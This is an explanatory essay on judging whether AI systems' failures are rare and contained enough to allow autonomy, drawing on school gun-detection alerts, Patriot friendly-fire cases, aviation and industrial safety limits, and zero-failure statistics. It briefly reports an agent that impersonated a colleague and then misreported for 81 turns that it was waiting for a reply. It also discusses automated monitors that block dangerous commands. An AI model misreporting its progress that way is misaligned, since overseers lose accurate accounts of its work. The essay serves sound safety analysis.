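# Showing that AI failures are rare and contained enough to justify autonomy

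## Why letting an AI system act alone depends on how it fails

An AI system acts autonomously when its output takes effect without a person approving it first. Spam filters do this when they move a message out of the inbox, driverless cars when they brake, and coding agents (language models that run commands on a computer) when they delete a file. All of these systems make mistakes, so whoever lets one act alone is assuming that its mistakes will be rare and that none will do unacceptable damage. Safety engineers developed methods for testing such assumptions about aircraft, nuclear reactors and other dangerous machines, but specialists disagree about how well those methods work for AI.

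### A false alarm, with and without a reviewer

On the evening of October 20, 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was sitting with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, with a Doritos bag in his pocket. Omnilert, a program that searches the school's camera images for guns, issued an alert about him. The vendor blamed the lighting and the way Allen had held the bag. The state's inspector general for education later concluded that the position and angle of his hand had set off the alert, The Baltimore Banner reported.

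The alert went first to people whose job was to check it. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), it went out at 7:04 pm, and by 7:06 three safety officials had looked at it and canceled it. Under the district's rules that ended the matter, at a cost of two minutes of their time. (Review is fallible too: Omnilert's own monitoring staff had already seen the image and passed it on as a likely gun.)

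But the alert also went to the principal's phone, for information only. The principal enlarged the image, missed the cancellation message, and at 7:17 reported a possible weapon to the school's police officer. Police arrived at 7:23. They pointed guns at Allen, handcuffed and searched him, The Baltimore Banner reported. The principal, rather than the system, decided to make the call, but the alert had the same effect as if nobody had checked it.

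If the district had connected Omnilert directly to police dispatch, the software would have been just as accurate, but officers would have set out for Allen at 7:04. Staff have received thousands of alerts since 2023, and the inspector general found that fewer than 1% required a call to the police. Without a reviewer, officers would have responded to the rest as well, and each needless call-out would have had some chance of ending as Allen's evening did.

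### Terms, and a formula for expected harm

Autonomy, then, is a matter of what a system is permitted to do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats it as a design decision separate from what the system can do, and grades it by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. If the Baltimore reviewers lost their power to cancel, they would change from approvers to observers with no change to the code. Approval also has limits, since it does not make a deleted file recoverable. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the design of the system determines who must approve an action, but whether anyone can undo it depends on the action itself.

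A failure is an output or action that breaks a requirement stated in advance, whether or not harm follows. The requirement must be stated in advance because whether a system failed depends on what it was required to do. After the Kenwood incident, both the vendor and the district said that the technology had worked as intended. That claim is defensible if the requirement was to flag anything that looks like a gun so that a person can check it, but if the requirement was to flag guns, the system failed. Engineers also distinguish a failure from what precedes it. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) defines a fault as the cause, such as a design mistake, and an error as the incorrect internal state that the fault produces. A failure occurs only if no person or mechanism corrects the error first.

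An edge case is an unusual situation in which a system that normally works may fail. Exposure is how much the system is used, in decisions, miles or hours, and the failure rate is the number of failures divided by exposure. Severity is how much harm a failure does once it has happened. Multiplying gives the harm to expect over a period:

expected harm = exposure × failure rate × average severity

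A hypothetical agent handles 200,000 refund claims a year, gets one in 2,000 wrong, and loses $40 each time. Its 100 mistakes a year cost its owner $4,000. A second agent handles the same number of claims and gets only one in two million wrong, but loses $40,000 when it does. It makes one mistake every ten years on average, so its expected cost is also $4,000 a year. A large retailer could treat the two agents as equal, but a shop that a $40,000 loss would bankrupt could not, and expected cost alone doesn't show this difference.

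The owner could limit the severity of failures directly, for instance by having the payment system refuse any refund above $500. Measures like this, which keep a failure from causing more than a stated amount of harm, are called containment. The cap would not make the second agent more accurate, but it would reduce the agent's expected cost to at most $50 a year.

### Why a good average is not enough

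Many tasks fail if any one step fails. If an agent gets 99.9% of its steps right and its errors are independent (one error doesn't change the chance of another), it has about a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of finishing 1,000 steps without an error. About half of its runs will have failed by step 693. To finish 99% of 1,000-step tasks without an error, it would need an error rate of about one step in 100,000 or lower.

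A failure that is rare for each user can happen often across all users. If a system fails once in a million uses, someone who uses it ten times a day would wait about 270 years, on average, for a failure. A company whose customers together use it a million times a day should expect one failure a day.

The 37% is only a baseline, because real agents do not have the same independent chance of failing at every step. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent might have a roughly constant chance of failure for each minute of work, measured by how long a human would need, which would give every agent a half-life. If that chance were constant, the tasks an agent finishes 80% of the time would be about a third as long as those it finishes half the time. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found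 that they were only between a quarter and a sixth as long, though the AI models tested are now old. Ord has since concluded that "AI agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate", and that the chance of failure falls as a task goes on.

That conclusion may also be premature. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that such curves cannot show whether agents become steadier with time. The pooled results would look the same if each task had its own constant failure rate and some tasks were harder than others.

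Two findings in Zhao's paper bear more directly on the assumption that failures are independent. The first comes from other researchers' analysis of repeated attempts at the same tasks. In 83% of the sets, the attempts all succeeded or all failed, compared with the roughly 60% that independence would predict. Failures cluster on particular tasks, so for a given average error rate, flawless runs are more common than they would otherwise be and bad runs are worse. The second comes from four experiments on two openly available models, in which Zhao doubled the number of steps and compared accuracy on the first steps, which both versions shared. Accuracy on those steps was lower in the longer version every time, apparently in large part because the longer task came with longer lists to work from. A per-step failure rate measured on short tasks can therefore underestimate the rate on long ones.

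Averages also don't show what kind of failure occurred. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that an accuracy score doesn't distinguish an agent that always fails on the same few tasks from one that fails at random, or a formatting slip from a deleted file. They also find that agents' reliability has improved much less than their accuracy. Their safety measure, like the formula above, multiplies the probability of a violation by its expected severity. They leave it out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% would look good on average.

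### Five conditions for bounded edge cases

It would be fair to call a system's failures bounded edge cases if they met five conditions:

1. They are infrequent. If not, small losses add up to more than the system saves, and people spend their time repairing its work.
2. Their severity is limited. Otherwise a single failure can cost more than years of correct decisions have earned, and for some systems there may be no recovering from it.
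3. They do not cluster. The formula gives the same total whether a thousand equal failures fall across a year or in one afternoon, but a team that can repair three a day will be overwhelmed in the second case. A faulty update that reaches every copy of a system at once is enough to cause this.
4. Someone, or some other system, notices them in time to act. An unnoticed mistake goes on doing harm, and later work builds on it.
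5. All of this stays true when conditions change, whether through new users, new tasks or a new version of the model. If it does not, the evidence describes a situation that no longer exists.

The fourth is easy to take for granted because agents leave detailed logs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Anyone reading the log as the agent worked could have stopped it within minutes.

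They then examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The original mistake typically entered about a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the log held evidence against the mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on it. An AI model did the labeling, so the exact percentages should be treated with some caution. The sample also leaves out runs in which an agent caught its own mistake and recovered, so the figures don't measure how often agents overlook their errors. They do show that evidence in a log does not prevent failure unless something responds to it.

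### Two views of a low failure rate

One view is that whether an AI system should act alone depends only on how often and how badly it fails compared with whoever would otherwise do the work. People make errors too, and since nobody demands perfection of a driver or a bookkeeper, it would be odd to demand it of software that does the same job.

An automated check can catch dangerous actions more reliably than a human approver. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked its user to approve each command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on replacing those requests with an automated check. The company hired 1,053 testers and replaced one approval request in each tester's session with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while the automated check blocked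 89% of them. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers may have been careless because they had no projects of their own at stake. Still, the gap is wide enough to count against treating human approval as a safe default. The result does not show that the automated check is safe enough for every purpose, since it missed 116 of the dangerous commands and Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

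The opposing view is that the kind and extent of AI failures are unknown, so a low observed rate does not justify trust. Bloomfield and Rushby make this argument in engineering terms. They define assurance as a rationally justified claim that failures will not exceed some bound, perhaps one in a million demands, and typically one in a billion in critical industries. Testing alone cannot support such claims; engineers also need to understand in detail how the system works and why it will keep working. They consider that understanding infeasible for machine learning at present, because developers arrive at a model's behavior by experiment on a limited set of examples and its inner workings are opaque. They would still allow AI to be used, but would place as little trust as possible in the AI component and surround it with simpler systems that monitor its behavior and that engineers can verify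 by ordinary means.

They add that many accidents involve no broken part, only an unforeseen interaction between parts that each work correctly. Kenwood comes close to this. The reviewers canceled the alert promptly and the cancellation message went out, but the principal was looking at an enlarged photograph.

The two sides can agree on every number in a test report and still disagree about autonomy, because they differ on whether the next million uses will resemble the last million. A defender of the first view can reply that human minds are opaque too, and that we license drivers based on a test and a clean record. That is true, but examiners have a lifetime's knowledge of how people go wrong, and drivers don't all have the same blind spots, whereas copies of a model share their flaws. How much this matters depends on the stakes. Bloomfield and Rushby say that testing by itself is insufficient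 "for anything more than everyday risks", so it might be enough for the refund agent, at least with its cap in place.

### Trust from evidence and trust from habit

In practice, people often extend autonomy without settling any of this, because nothing has gone wrong so far. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) calls trust warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it, so that making the system worse would, in principle, lower the trust. Otherwise the trust is unwarranted, even if the system never fails.

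Trust tends to grow with use. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) cites evidence that people's trust in robots starts low and rises with hands-on experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found the same pattern among Claude Code users. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Habit probably doesn't fully explain this, because experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they had moved from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in. But some of those interruptions were not meant to catch failures, and a common reason was that the agent was slow or stuck.

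Habit is easier to see in the experiment with the dangerous commands. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. They could have recognized the danger just by reading the command, although fifty harmless requests are some evidence that the next will be harmless too.

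## Deciding what counts as a failure and how many are tolerable

Evaluators can count a system's failures and compare the count with a limit chosen in advance, rather than trust the system out of habit. The count depends on five choices: the operating domain, the events that count as failures, the severity classes, the unit of exposure, and the judge (the person, rule or model that decides whether each output is a failure). Each choice can make the same system look safe or unsafe. The Patriot missile system's record in Iraq in 2003 is a good example of this because several official bodies investigated it.

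### The operating domain

Patriot is a US Army air-defense system. Its radar tracks objects in the sky, its software classifies them, and its crew fires interceptor missiles at threats. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado, which the software had classified as an anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on radar), and a US Navy F/A-18, which it had classified as a ballistic missile. Three airmen died. In the Tornado's case the crew launched the missile, so Patriot did not act alone in the strict sense. But the Army trained its crews to engage early and trust the system, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), and this crew had about a minute to decide. (A later US Army report puts it at less than ten seconds.)

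The operating domain is the stated set of conditions (places, tasks, inputs, users) in which a system may act alone. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reported that Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight clear successes and one probable one. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. The board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic way of operating, which would be necessary under heavy missile attack, was poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft. The two shootings fall outside the domain if it is defined as "heavy missile attack", but belong in the record if it is defined as "wherever the Army sends a battery".

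The software's rules for recognizing anti-radiation missiles had a similar problem. They were very broad because engineers had based them on the many such missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado fit the rules as it began its descent to base. The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry thought the rules should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

A person who approves each action can notice that conditions have changed. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) points out that without this live oversight, somebody has to define in advance what the system may and may not do. The paper adds that designers cannot build controls that limit failures if the context changes or the scope of action is unconstrained. For example, "handle customer email" is too loose a domain, but a programmer could enforce "answer questions in English about the delivery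 of existing orders, and pass everything else to a person."

A developer can also abuse the domain by redrawing it after each failure, excluding first rain, then darkness, then roadworks, until the record is clean. Aviation has a partial defense against this. According to *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for makers of large airplanes, equipment must work throughout the operating conditions in the flight manual. If an airplane is designed to land in very poor visibility, the safety analysis should usually assume poor visibility, so the manufacturer can't use the rarity of fog to make a dangerous failure look rare.

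### Which events count, and the problem of base rates

According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense' (2004)*, US Central Command found that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. If a failure is a breach of procedure, then, the destruction of the Tornado was not one. If it is firing on a friendly aircraft, there were two failures in the war. If it is classifying a friendly aircraft as a missile, there may have been more, since a wrong label does no harm when nobody fires. (Counts of driverless-car crashes depend in the same way on which crashes a company must report.)

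*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an Army researcher's review of how the service had handled the human side of the system, reports that a series of operational tests had exposed the misclassification problem before the war. The Army assumed that operators would compensate, but never tested whether they could. In a later test of revised software, friendly-fire shootings and the conditions that lead to them were still too frequent, yet the request to release the software mostly ignored the human problems. Hawley blames this partly on the Army's test categories, which treated soldiers' performance as a support issue, separate from the performance of the system. A test that counts only hardware and software failures can give a good result for a weapon that its crew cannot use safely.

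Classifiers make two kinds of mistake, and a requirement needs a limit for each. A false alarm is a harmless object that the classifier flags, and a miss is a real target that it doesn't. How much a flag is worth also depends on the base rate, which is the proportion of real targets among everything the classifier examines. Suppose that one object in 10,000 is a real target, and that the classifier finds 99% of targets and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else. Out of a million objects:

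| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real targets | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Other objects | about 1,000 | about 998,900 | 999,900 |

Only 99 of about 1,099 flagged objects are targets, or 9%. If a system fires at whatever it flags, about ten of every eleven shots will hit something harmless. Yet the classifier classifies 99.9% of all objects correctly, and its maker could truthfully advertise that figure. A program that never flagged anything would miss every target and score higher, at 99.99%.

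The same classifier looks excellent where targets are common. If one object in 100 is a target, 91% of its flags are correct. To reach 90% at the original base rate, engineers would have to cut false alarms from one harmless object in 1,000 to about one in 90,000. A test in which half the examples are targets would hide this difficulty, because almost every flag would be correct. Patriot's crews had the same problem. The board of inquiry found that they had trained to recognize generic threats rather than the specific threats in Iraq or false alarms.

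### Severity classes

Engineers assign failures to classes so that they can set a stricter limit for the worse ones. The FAA has five classes for failure conditions on large airplanes:

| Class | Typical effect | Permitted average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit |
| Minor | Physical discomfort, slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 or less |
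| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | About 1 in 10 million or less |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the airplane | About 1 in a billion or less |

Moving a failure up one class makes its limit a hundred times stricter, so developers have a financial incentive to argue that it belongs one class down. Such disputes are easier to settle for airplanes, where engineers largely agree on what each failure would do, than for software agents. Deleting a file might be minor if a backup exists and major if it does not, and the agent's developer may not know which customers keep backups. The cautious course is to classify each failure by the worst harm it could plausibly cause in the stated domain, because counting only the harm that actually followed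 can make an agent look safer than it is when it was just lucky.

Evaluators must separately decide how much more weight to give severe failures. In their work on agent reliability, Rabanser and colleagues give a low-severity violation a weight of 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a high one 1. If one agent commits 40 low-severity violations in 1,000 tasks and another commits ten high-severity ones in the same number of tasks, multiplying frequency by average severity gives 0.01 for each, so both get a safety score of 0.99. Aviation allows minor failures a million times as often as catastrophic ones, whereas these weights count one high-severity violation the same as four low-severity ones. Such weights may be adequate for comparing research models, but someone about to give an agent access to bank accounts should ask for the number of high-severity violations separately.

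### The unit of exposure

Two of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units in Iraq were against friendly aircraft. Hawley calls that 18% rate unacceptable. Over 41,000 coalition sorties, the same two failures come to about one in 20,000. The Defense Science Board points out that some 60 Patriot units, watching all those flights, could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. By that estimate, the failure rate per observation was one in a million or less.

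All three figures are correct. The rate per engagement matters to an officer deciding whether to trust the next recommendation to fire, the rate per sortie to a pilot, and the rate per observation to an engineer comparing two versions of the software. The rate per observation is the most likely to mislead anyone else because, as the board noted, even a very improbable failure can lead to a friendly-fire incident when there are millions of observations.

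For software agents, the number of actions is the easiest denominator to inflate. An agent that makes one serious mistake in 10,000 actions, and needs 1,000 actions per task, will make one about every ten tasks. If a new version takes twice as many actions per task only because it reads more files, its failure rate per action halves, but its users are no safer. A less misleading denominator would include only actions that change something, such as payments, deletions and messages.

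### The judge

A judge is itself a classifier, so it has the same base-rate problem. If an agent fails once in 10,000 outputs, and the judge catches every failure but wrongly flags one good output in 1,000, then it will flag about 1,100 of a million outputs, only 100 of which are failures. People can correct this fairly easily by rechecking the 1,100. Missed failures are harder to correct. If the judge misses half of them, the failure rate measured after rechecking will be half the true rate, and the 50 missed failures will be among more than 998,000 outputs that nobody has a reason to check.

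A judge can also misgrade an agent because the answer key is wrong. One of the tests that Rabanser and colleagues used, τ-bench, simulates customer service. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 original airline tasks, such as wrong answers in the key or ambiguous instructions. Rabanser and colleagues removed those tasks and compared results on the full set with results on the remaining 26. Accuracy was much higher on those 26. The agents also appeared better at predicting their own success, because a faulty key makes an agent look overconfident when it solves a task and says that it is confident. Consistency and robustness did not reliably improve. Because the errors affected these measures differently, no single correction factor would have repaired the old scores.

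### Twelve measures of an agent's reliability

Rabanser and colleagues have made the most thorough attempt so far to define failure for AI agents in terms other than the proportion of tasks completed. They surveyed aviation, nuclear power, the car industry and process control, took from them four dimensions of reliability, and devised twelve measures:

| Dimension | Question | Measures |
|---|---|---|
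| Consistency | Does the agent do the same thing when it repeats a task? | Success or failure; mix of actions; order of actions; cost and time |
| Robustness | Does it cope when conditions change? | Faults in its tools; changed data formats; reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Does its stated confidence show when it will fail? | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score |
| Safety | How often does it break constraints, and how badly? | Compliance; severity of harm |

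The predictability measures are calibration, discrimination and the Brier score. An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its success rate, so that it succeeds on 80% of the tasks for which it states 80% confidence. It discriminates well if it is more confident about the tasks it gets right than about those it gets wrong. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time and always says "80%" is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence doesn't help anyone decide which cases to hand back to a person. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination, and is based on the squared gap between the stated confidence and the result.

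The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Besides the 26 airline tasks, they used GAIA, a set of 165 general-assistant tasks that involve web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. Each agent attempted each task five times under the same conditions. The team also reworded each instruction in five ways, changed the format of the tools, and made tools fail with 20% probability. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was. They used a language model to check for broken constraints, such as changing a booking without authorization or charging the wrong amount.

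Their score for consistent outcomes measures how reliably an agent gets the same result on a task, whether that result is success or failure. If *p* is the proportion of runs in which an agent completes a task, its score for that task is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that succeeds five times out of five scores 1, and so does one that fails all five times. Four successes give 0.36, and three give 0.04. The score penalizes agents with unpredictable results, including some that are usually right.

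Over the 24 months the models span, overall reliability rose only slightly, with moderate gains on the customer-service tasks and hardly any on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every run. They tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Most of the agents coped well with broken tools, but many had trouble with reworded requests. One would expect roughly the opposite from conventional software.

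Agents have become safer. The newest models broke markedly fewer constraints, and most of the remaining violations were of low or moderate severity. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. The overall score does not reflect this improvement because it averages only consistency, robustness and predictability. The researchers treat any decline in safety as a breach of a hard constraint, and they are right to keep it out of the average. If safety were a fourth equal part, a fall from 1.00 to 0.99 would lower the average by only 0.0025, and an agent could make that up by becoming slightly more regular in how much time and money it spends. Calibration also improved noticeably. Some of what held the overall score down, such as taking different routes to the same correct answer, matters to an auditor but may not harm a customer.

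The evidence is also narrow, covering two sets of tasks with one software framework for each. A language model judged safety, and the researchers call their choice of measures and weights subjective. They recommend that an organization set minimum scores an agent must meet before leaving a trial, and that these minimums rise with the agent's autonomy. They say an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but still be unacceptable acting alone.

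### Limits in aviation and industry

The best-known numerical limit for a dangerous machine is aviation's one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. It began as a rough estimate. In the 1960s, British regulators preparing to certify Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of them came from the design of the airplane's systems. They concluded that system failures should cause fewer than one severe accident per ten million hours. Analyzing every hazard together proved impractical, so they assumed that an airplane's systems could fail catastrophically in no more than 100 ways and gave each an equal share of that limit, which came to one failure per billion hours.

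The limit therefore applies to each failure condition, and the FAA says that it is not a target for the accident rate. If an agent with access to a company's computers had 1,000 ways to cause a catastrophe, each exactly at the limit of one per billion hours, the total would be one catastrophe per million hours. Applying the limit also requires a full list of failure conditions, which nobody knows how to write for such an agent.

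Aviation also generally requires that no single failure lead to a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure is. An AI model would break this rule if its commands took effect without an independent check and a single wrong command could be catastrophic. The FAA does not accept a low calculated probability as sufficient if experience shows that the failure can happen.

Factories and process plants have a more general standard, IEC 61508, which covers electronic systems that perform safety functions, such as shutting down a reactor vessel when the pressure gets too high. It has four safety integrity levels. For a function that a plant needs once a year or less, the limit is a probability of failing when needed. For one in frequent or continuous use, it is a rate of dangerous failures per hour:

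| Level | Probability of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

Picking a level and requiring an AI system to meet its figure would misapply the standard. The software company itemis explains that these figures apply to random hardware failures, such as a worn-out relay. Faults in a specification or a program are systematic, meaning the same conditions cause them every time, and itemis says that probabilities cannot meaningfully describe them. For those faults, the standard instead sets requirements for how engineers develop the system, and these become stricter at higher levels. The FAA takes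 a similar approach to systems too complex to test exhaustively.

An AI model's mistakes are mostly systematic. One can measure how often they occur on a given mix of inputs, but the rate applies only while that mix stays the same, so it is not a property of the model in the way that a wear rate is a property of a relay. The standard is changing to take account of AI. The 61508 Association expects a third edition in early 2027, according to its *Standards Development*. Draft text from BSI, the British standards body, extends the standard to two classes of AI software, one of which must also meet further requirements from another standard.

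### As low as reasonably practicable

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, which Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) published in 2001, divides risks to individuals into three regions. A yearly risk of death above one in 1,000 for a worker, or one in 10,000 for a member of the public who has the risk imposed on them, is unacceptable whatever the benefits, with rare exceptions. A yearly risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. In between, people may tolerate the risk for its benefits, provided that it is as low as reasonably practicable. This means that whoever creates the risk must keep reducing it until the next precaution would cost grossly more than it is worth. In 2025 HSE said that it did not intend to change these principles.

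The approach differs most from a fixed limit in the middle region. Under a fixed limit, a company whose agent meets its target has no reason to add a cheap safeguard, such as a ten-minute delay before deletions become permanent. Under the British rule, it has to add the safeguard or explain why the cost would be grossly disproportionate. The obligation also grows as technology improves, because precautions that were too expensive can become cheap within a couple of years.

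A limit on the risk to each person does not limit the total harm. If a product used by 100 million people exposed each of them to a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death, every user would be in the broadly acceptable region and about 100 would die each year. HSE recognizes that low individual risks can add up to something society won't accept, and it has a separate criterion for major industrial sites, where an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if it is estimated to happen more than once in 5,000 years. HSE warns against applying that figure to very different kinds of risk. Limits for AI systems that could do harm on a far larger scale need a different argument.

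### Better than a person

Many people would replace all these numbers with a simpler test of whether the system is safer than the person it replaces. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, argued in *The Enemy of Good* (2017) that driverless cars should go on sale once they are slightly safer than the average human driver. They modeled hundreds of futures and compared releasing cars that were 10% safer with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Early release saved more lives in nearly all of these futures, in some cases hundreds of thousands more, because the cars began replacing less safe human drivers sooner and kept improving after release.

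Philip Koopman, a driverless-car safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks that driverless cars could be safer than human drivers on average and still not be safe enough. One reason is that they could shift risk onto other people. If human drivers in a city killed 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians a year, driverless cars that killed 50 occupants and 40 pedestrians would be 10% safer overall but would double the danger to pedestrians, who never agreed to ride in one. Another reason is negligence. A human driver who runs a red light and kills someone cannot escape blame by pointing to years of careful driving, and Koopman would hold a computer driver to the same standard. He also questions using the average human driver as the benchmark, because that average includes drunk and exhausted drivers.

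These objections do not refute Kalra and Groves's arithmetic. If their assumptions hold, more people die with every year of waiting, and anyone who would delay the cars to protect pedestrians has to justify the deaths of occupants in the meantime. But the arithmetic supports early deployment only if it is acceptable to move risk from one group to another as long as the total falls, and safety regulators do not ordinarily accept that. HSE's limit is ten times stricter for people who have a risk imposed on them than for workers. A reasonable rule would require fewer deaths in total, no large increase for any group outside the car, and no conduct that would be negligent in a person. Under that rule, running a red light on an empty street would count as a failure even if nobody was hurt.

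The comparison is also weak for office work because it leaves out volume. A clerk who makes 10,000 entries a year and gets one in 1,000 wrong makes ten mistakes. An agent with half the error rate that makes 365,000 entries a year will make about 180. The agent is less likely to get any given entry wrong, but whoever corrects the mistakes has 18 times as many to fix.

### A limit for a fleet of agents

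Suppose a company runs 100,000 agents and each takes 1,000 actions a day. Together they take 36.5 billion actions a year. If the company decides it can tolerate one serious harm a year across the fleet, the permitted rate is one per 36.5 billion actions.

For a single agent, the limit is one serious harm in 100,000 years of service. If the agents work around the clock, the fleet runs for 876 million hours a year, so the limit is about 1.1 serious harms per billion hours. That is close to aviation's figure for a single catastrophic failure condition and would fall within the strictest level of IEC 61508, though the harm may be much less severe than a plane crash. The limit is so low because the fleet is so large. A company that tolerated the same number of serious harms a year but ran only ten agents could accept a rate 10,000 times higher.

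Now suppose that only one failure in 1,000 leads to serious harm, because spending caps, backups and delays stop the rest. The company could then tolerate 1,000 failures a year, or about 2.7 in 100 million per action. Per hour, this is about 1.1 in a million, which corresponds to the least strict level of the industrial standard. (The comparison is only one of scale, given that the standard's figures are for hardware.)

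Whether one serious harm a year is the right tolerance depends on what the harm is and who suffers it. If each agent served one person, only those people were at risk, and the harm was a death, each person would face a yearly risk of one in 100,000. That is in HSE's middle region, so the company would still have to take every reasonably practicable precaution to protect them. If the harm were a $40,000 loss to the company itself, the company could set the money aside.

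The company would also need evidence for both the failure rate and the fraction of failures that its safeguards stop. If one failure in 100 got past the safeguards instead of one in 1,000, the fleet would cause ten serious harms a year while still meeting its limit on failures.

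## What a record without failures can prove

The simplest evidence for a low failure rate is a long period of use without failures. Such a record gives an upper bound on the failure rate that is easy to calculate but falls slowly as use continues. Showing that failures happen less than once in a million uses takes about three million uses without a failure.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose an agent fails on each trial with probability *p*, and the trials are independent. Its chance of completing *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 1%, that chance is 37% for 100 trials and just under 5% for 299. So if an agent completes 299 trials without a failure, either its failure rate is below 1% or it got a result that had less than a 5% chance of happening.

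To find the 95% upper confidence bound, one looks for the failure rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the statistical rule of three, 1,000 trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents' reliability, uses this rule to set its sample size. To claim that an agent does damage in fewer than 1% of runs, the testers need a few hundred runs without any damage.

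The 95% means that a system with a failure rate at or above the bound would produce such a clean record at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the true rate lies below the bound. *CORE-RL* (2026), which applies an exact version of the bound to control programs that learned by trial and error, separates this confidence level, which reflects the uncertainty of a limited test, from the failure rate an owner will tolerate, which reflects appetite for risk. Raising confidence from 95% to 99% takes about 50% more testing, while showing a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as much.

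A short record without failures proves very little. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) discusses letting an agent take a type of action unattended after ten clean approvals, a number somebody chose rather than derived. Ten clean trials cannot rule out a failure rate of 26%. If the owner initially considered every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, the chance of a failure on the eleventh trial would still be one in 12. Ruling out rates above 0.5% would take about 600 clean approvals, and an agent with that failure rate would still fail five times, on average, in its next 1,000 actions. The paper also points out that approvals measure how often the agent fails under review, but the owner needs to know how often it fails without review.

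The bound also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble actual use, that nobody changes the system, and that the judge catches every failure. If the judge misses half of the failures, the bound doubles from 3/*n* to 6/*n*. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which derives statistical certificates for multi-step agents, warns that people may misuse such certificates as unconditional safety claims, although the certificates depend on assumptions that audits do not test.

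### Records with a few failures

Most long records contain some failures. When failures are rare and independent, their number follows the Poisson distribution. If a system would fail *m* times on average over a test of this length, the chance that it fails exactly *k* times is e^(−*m*) × *m*^*k* / *k*!. The upper bound after *k* failures is the value of *m* at which *k* or fewer failures would have a 5% chance. With no failures, solving e^(−*m*) = 0.05 gives 3.0, which is the rule of three. With one failure, solving e^(−*m*) × (1 + *m*) = 0.05 gives 4.74. Dividing *m* by the number of trials gives the bound as a rate.

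| Failures seen | 95% upper bound on *m* | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.74 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.30 | about 6,300 |
| 3 | 7.75 | about 7,800 |
| 5 | 10.51 | about 10,500 |
| 10 | 16.96 | about 17,000 |

A test can allow one failure, but it then has to be more than 50% longer than a test that allows none. Evaluators have to set the length and the number of failures allowed in advance. If they extend the test whenever the system fails too often, a bad system gets several chances to pass, and its probability of eventually passing is higher than 5%.

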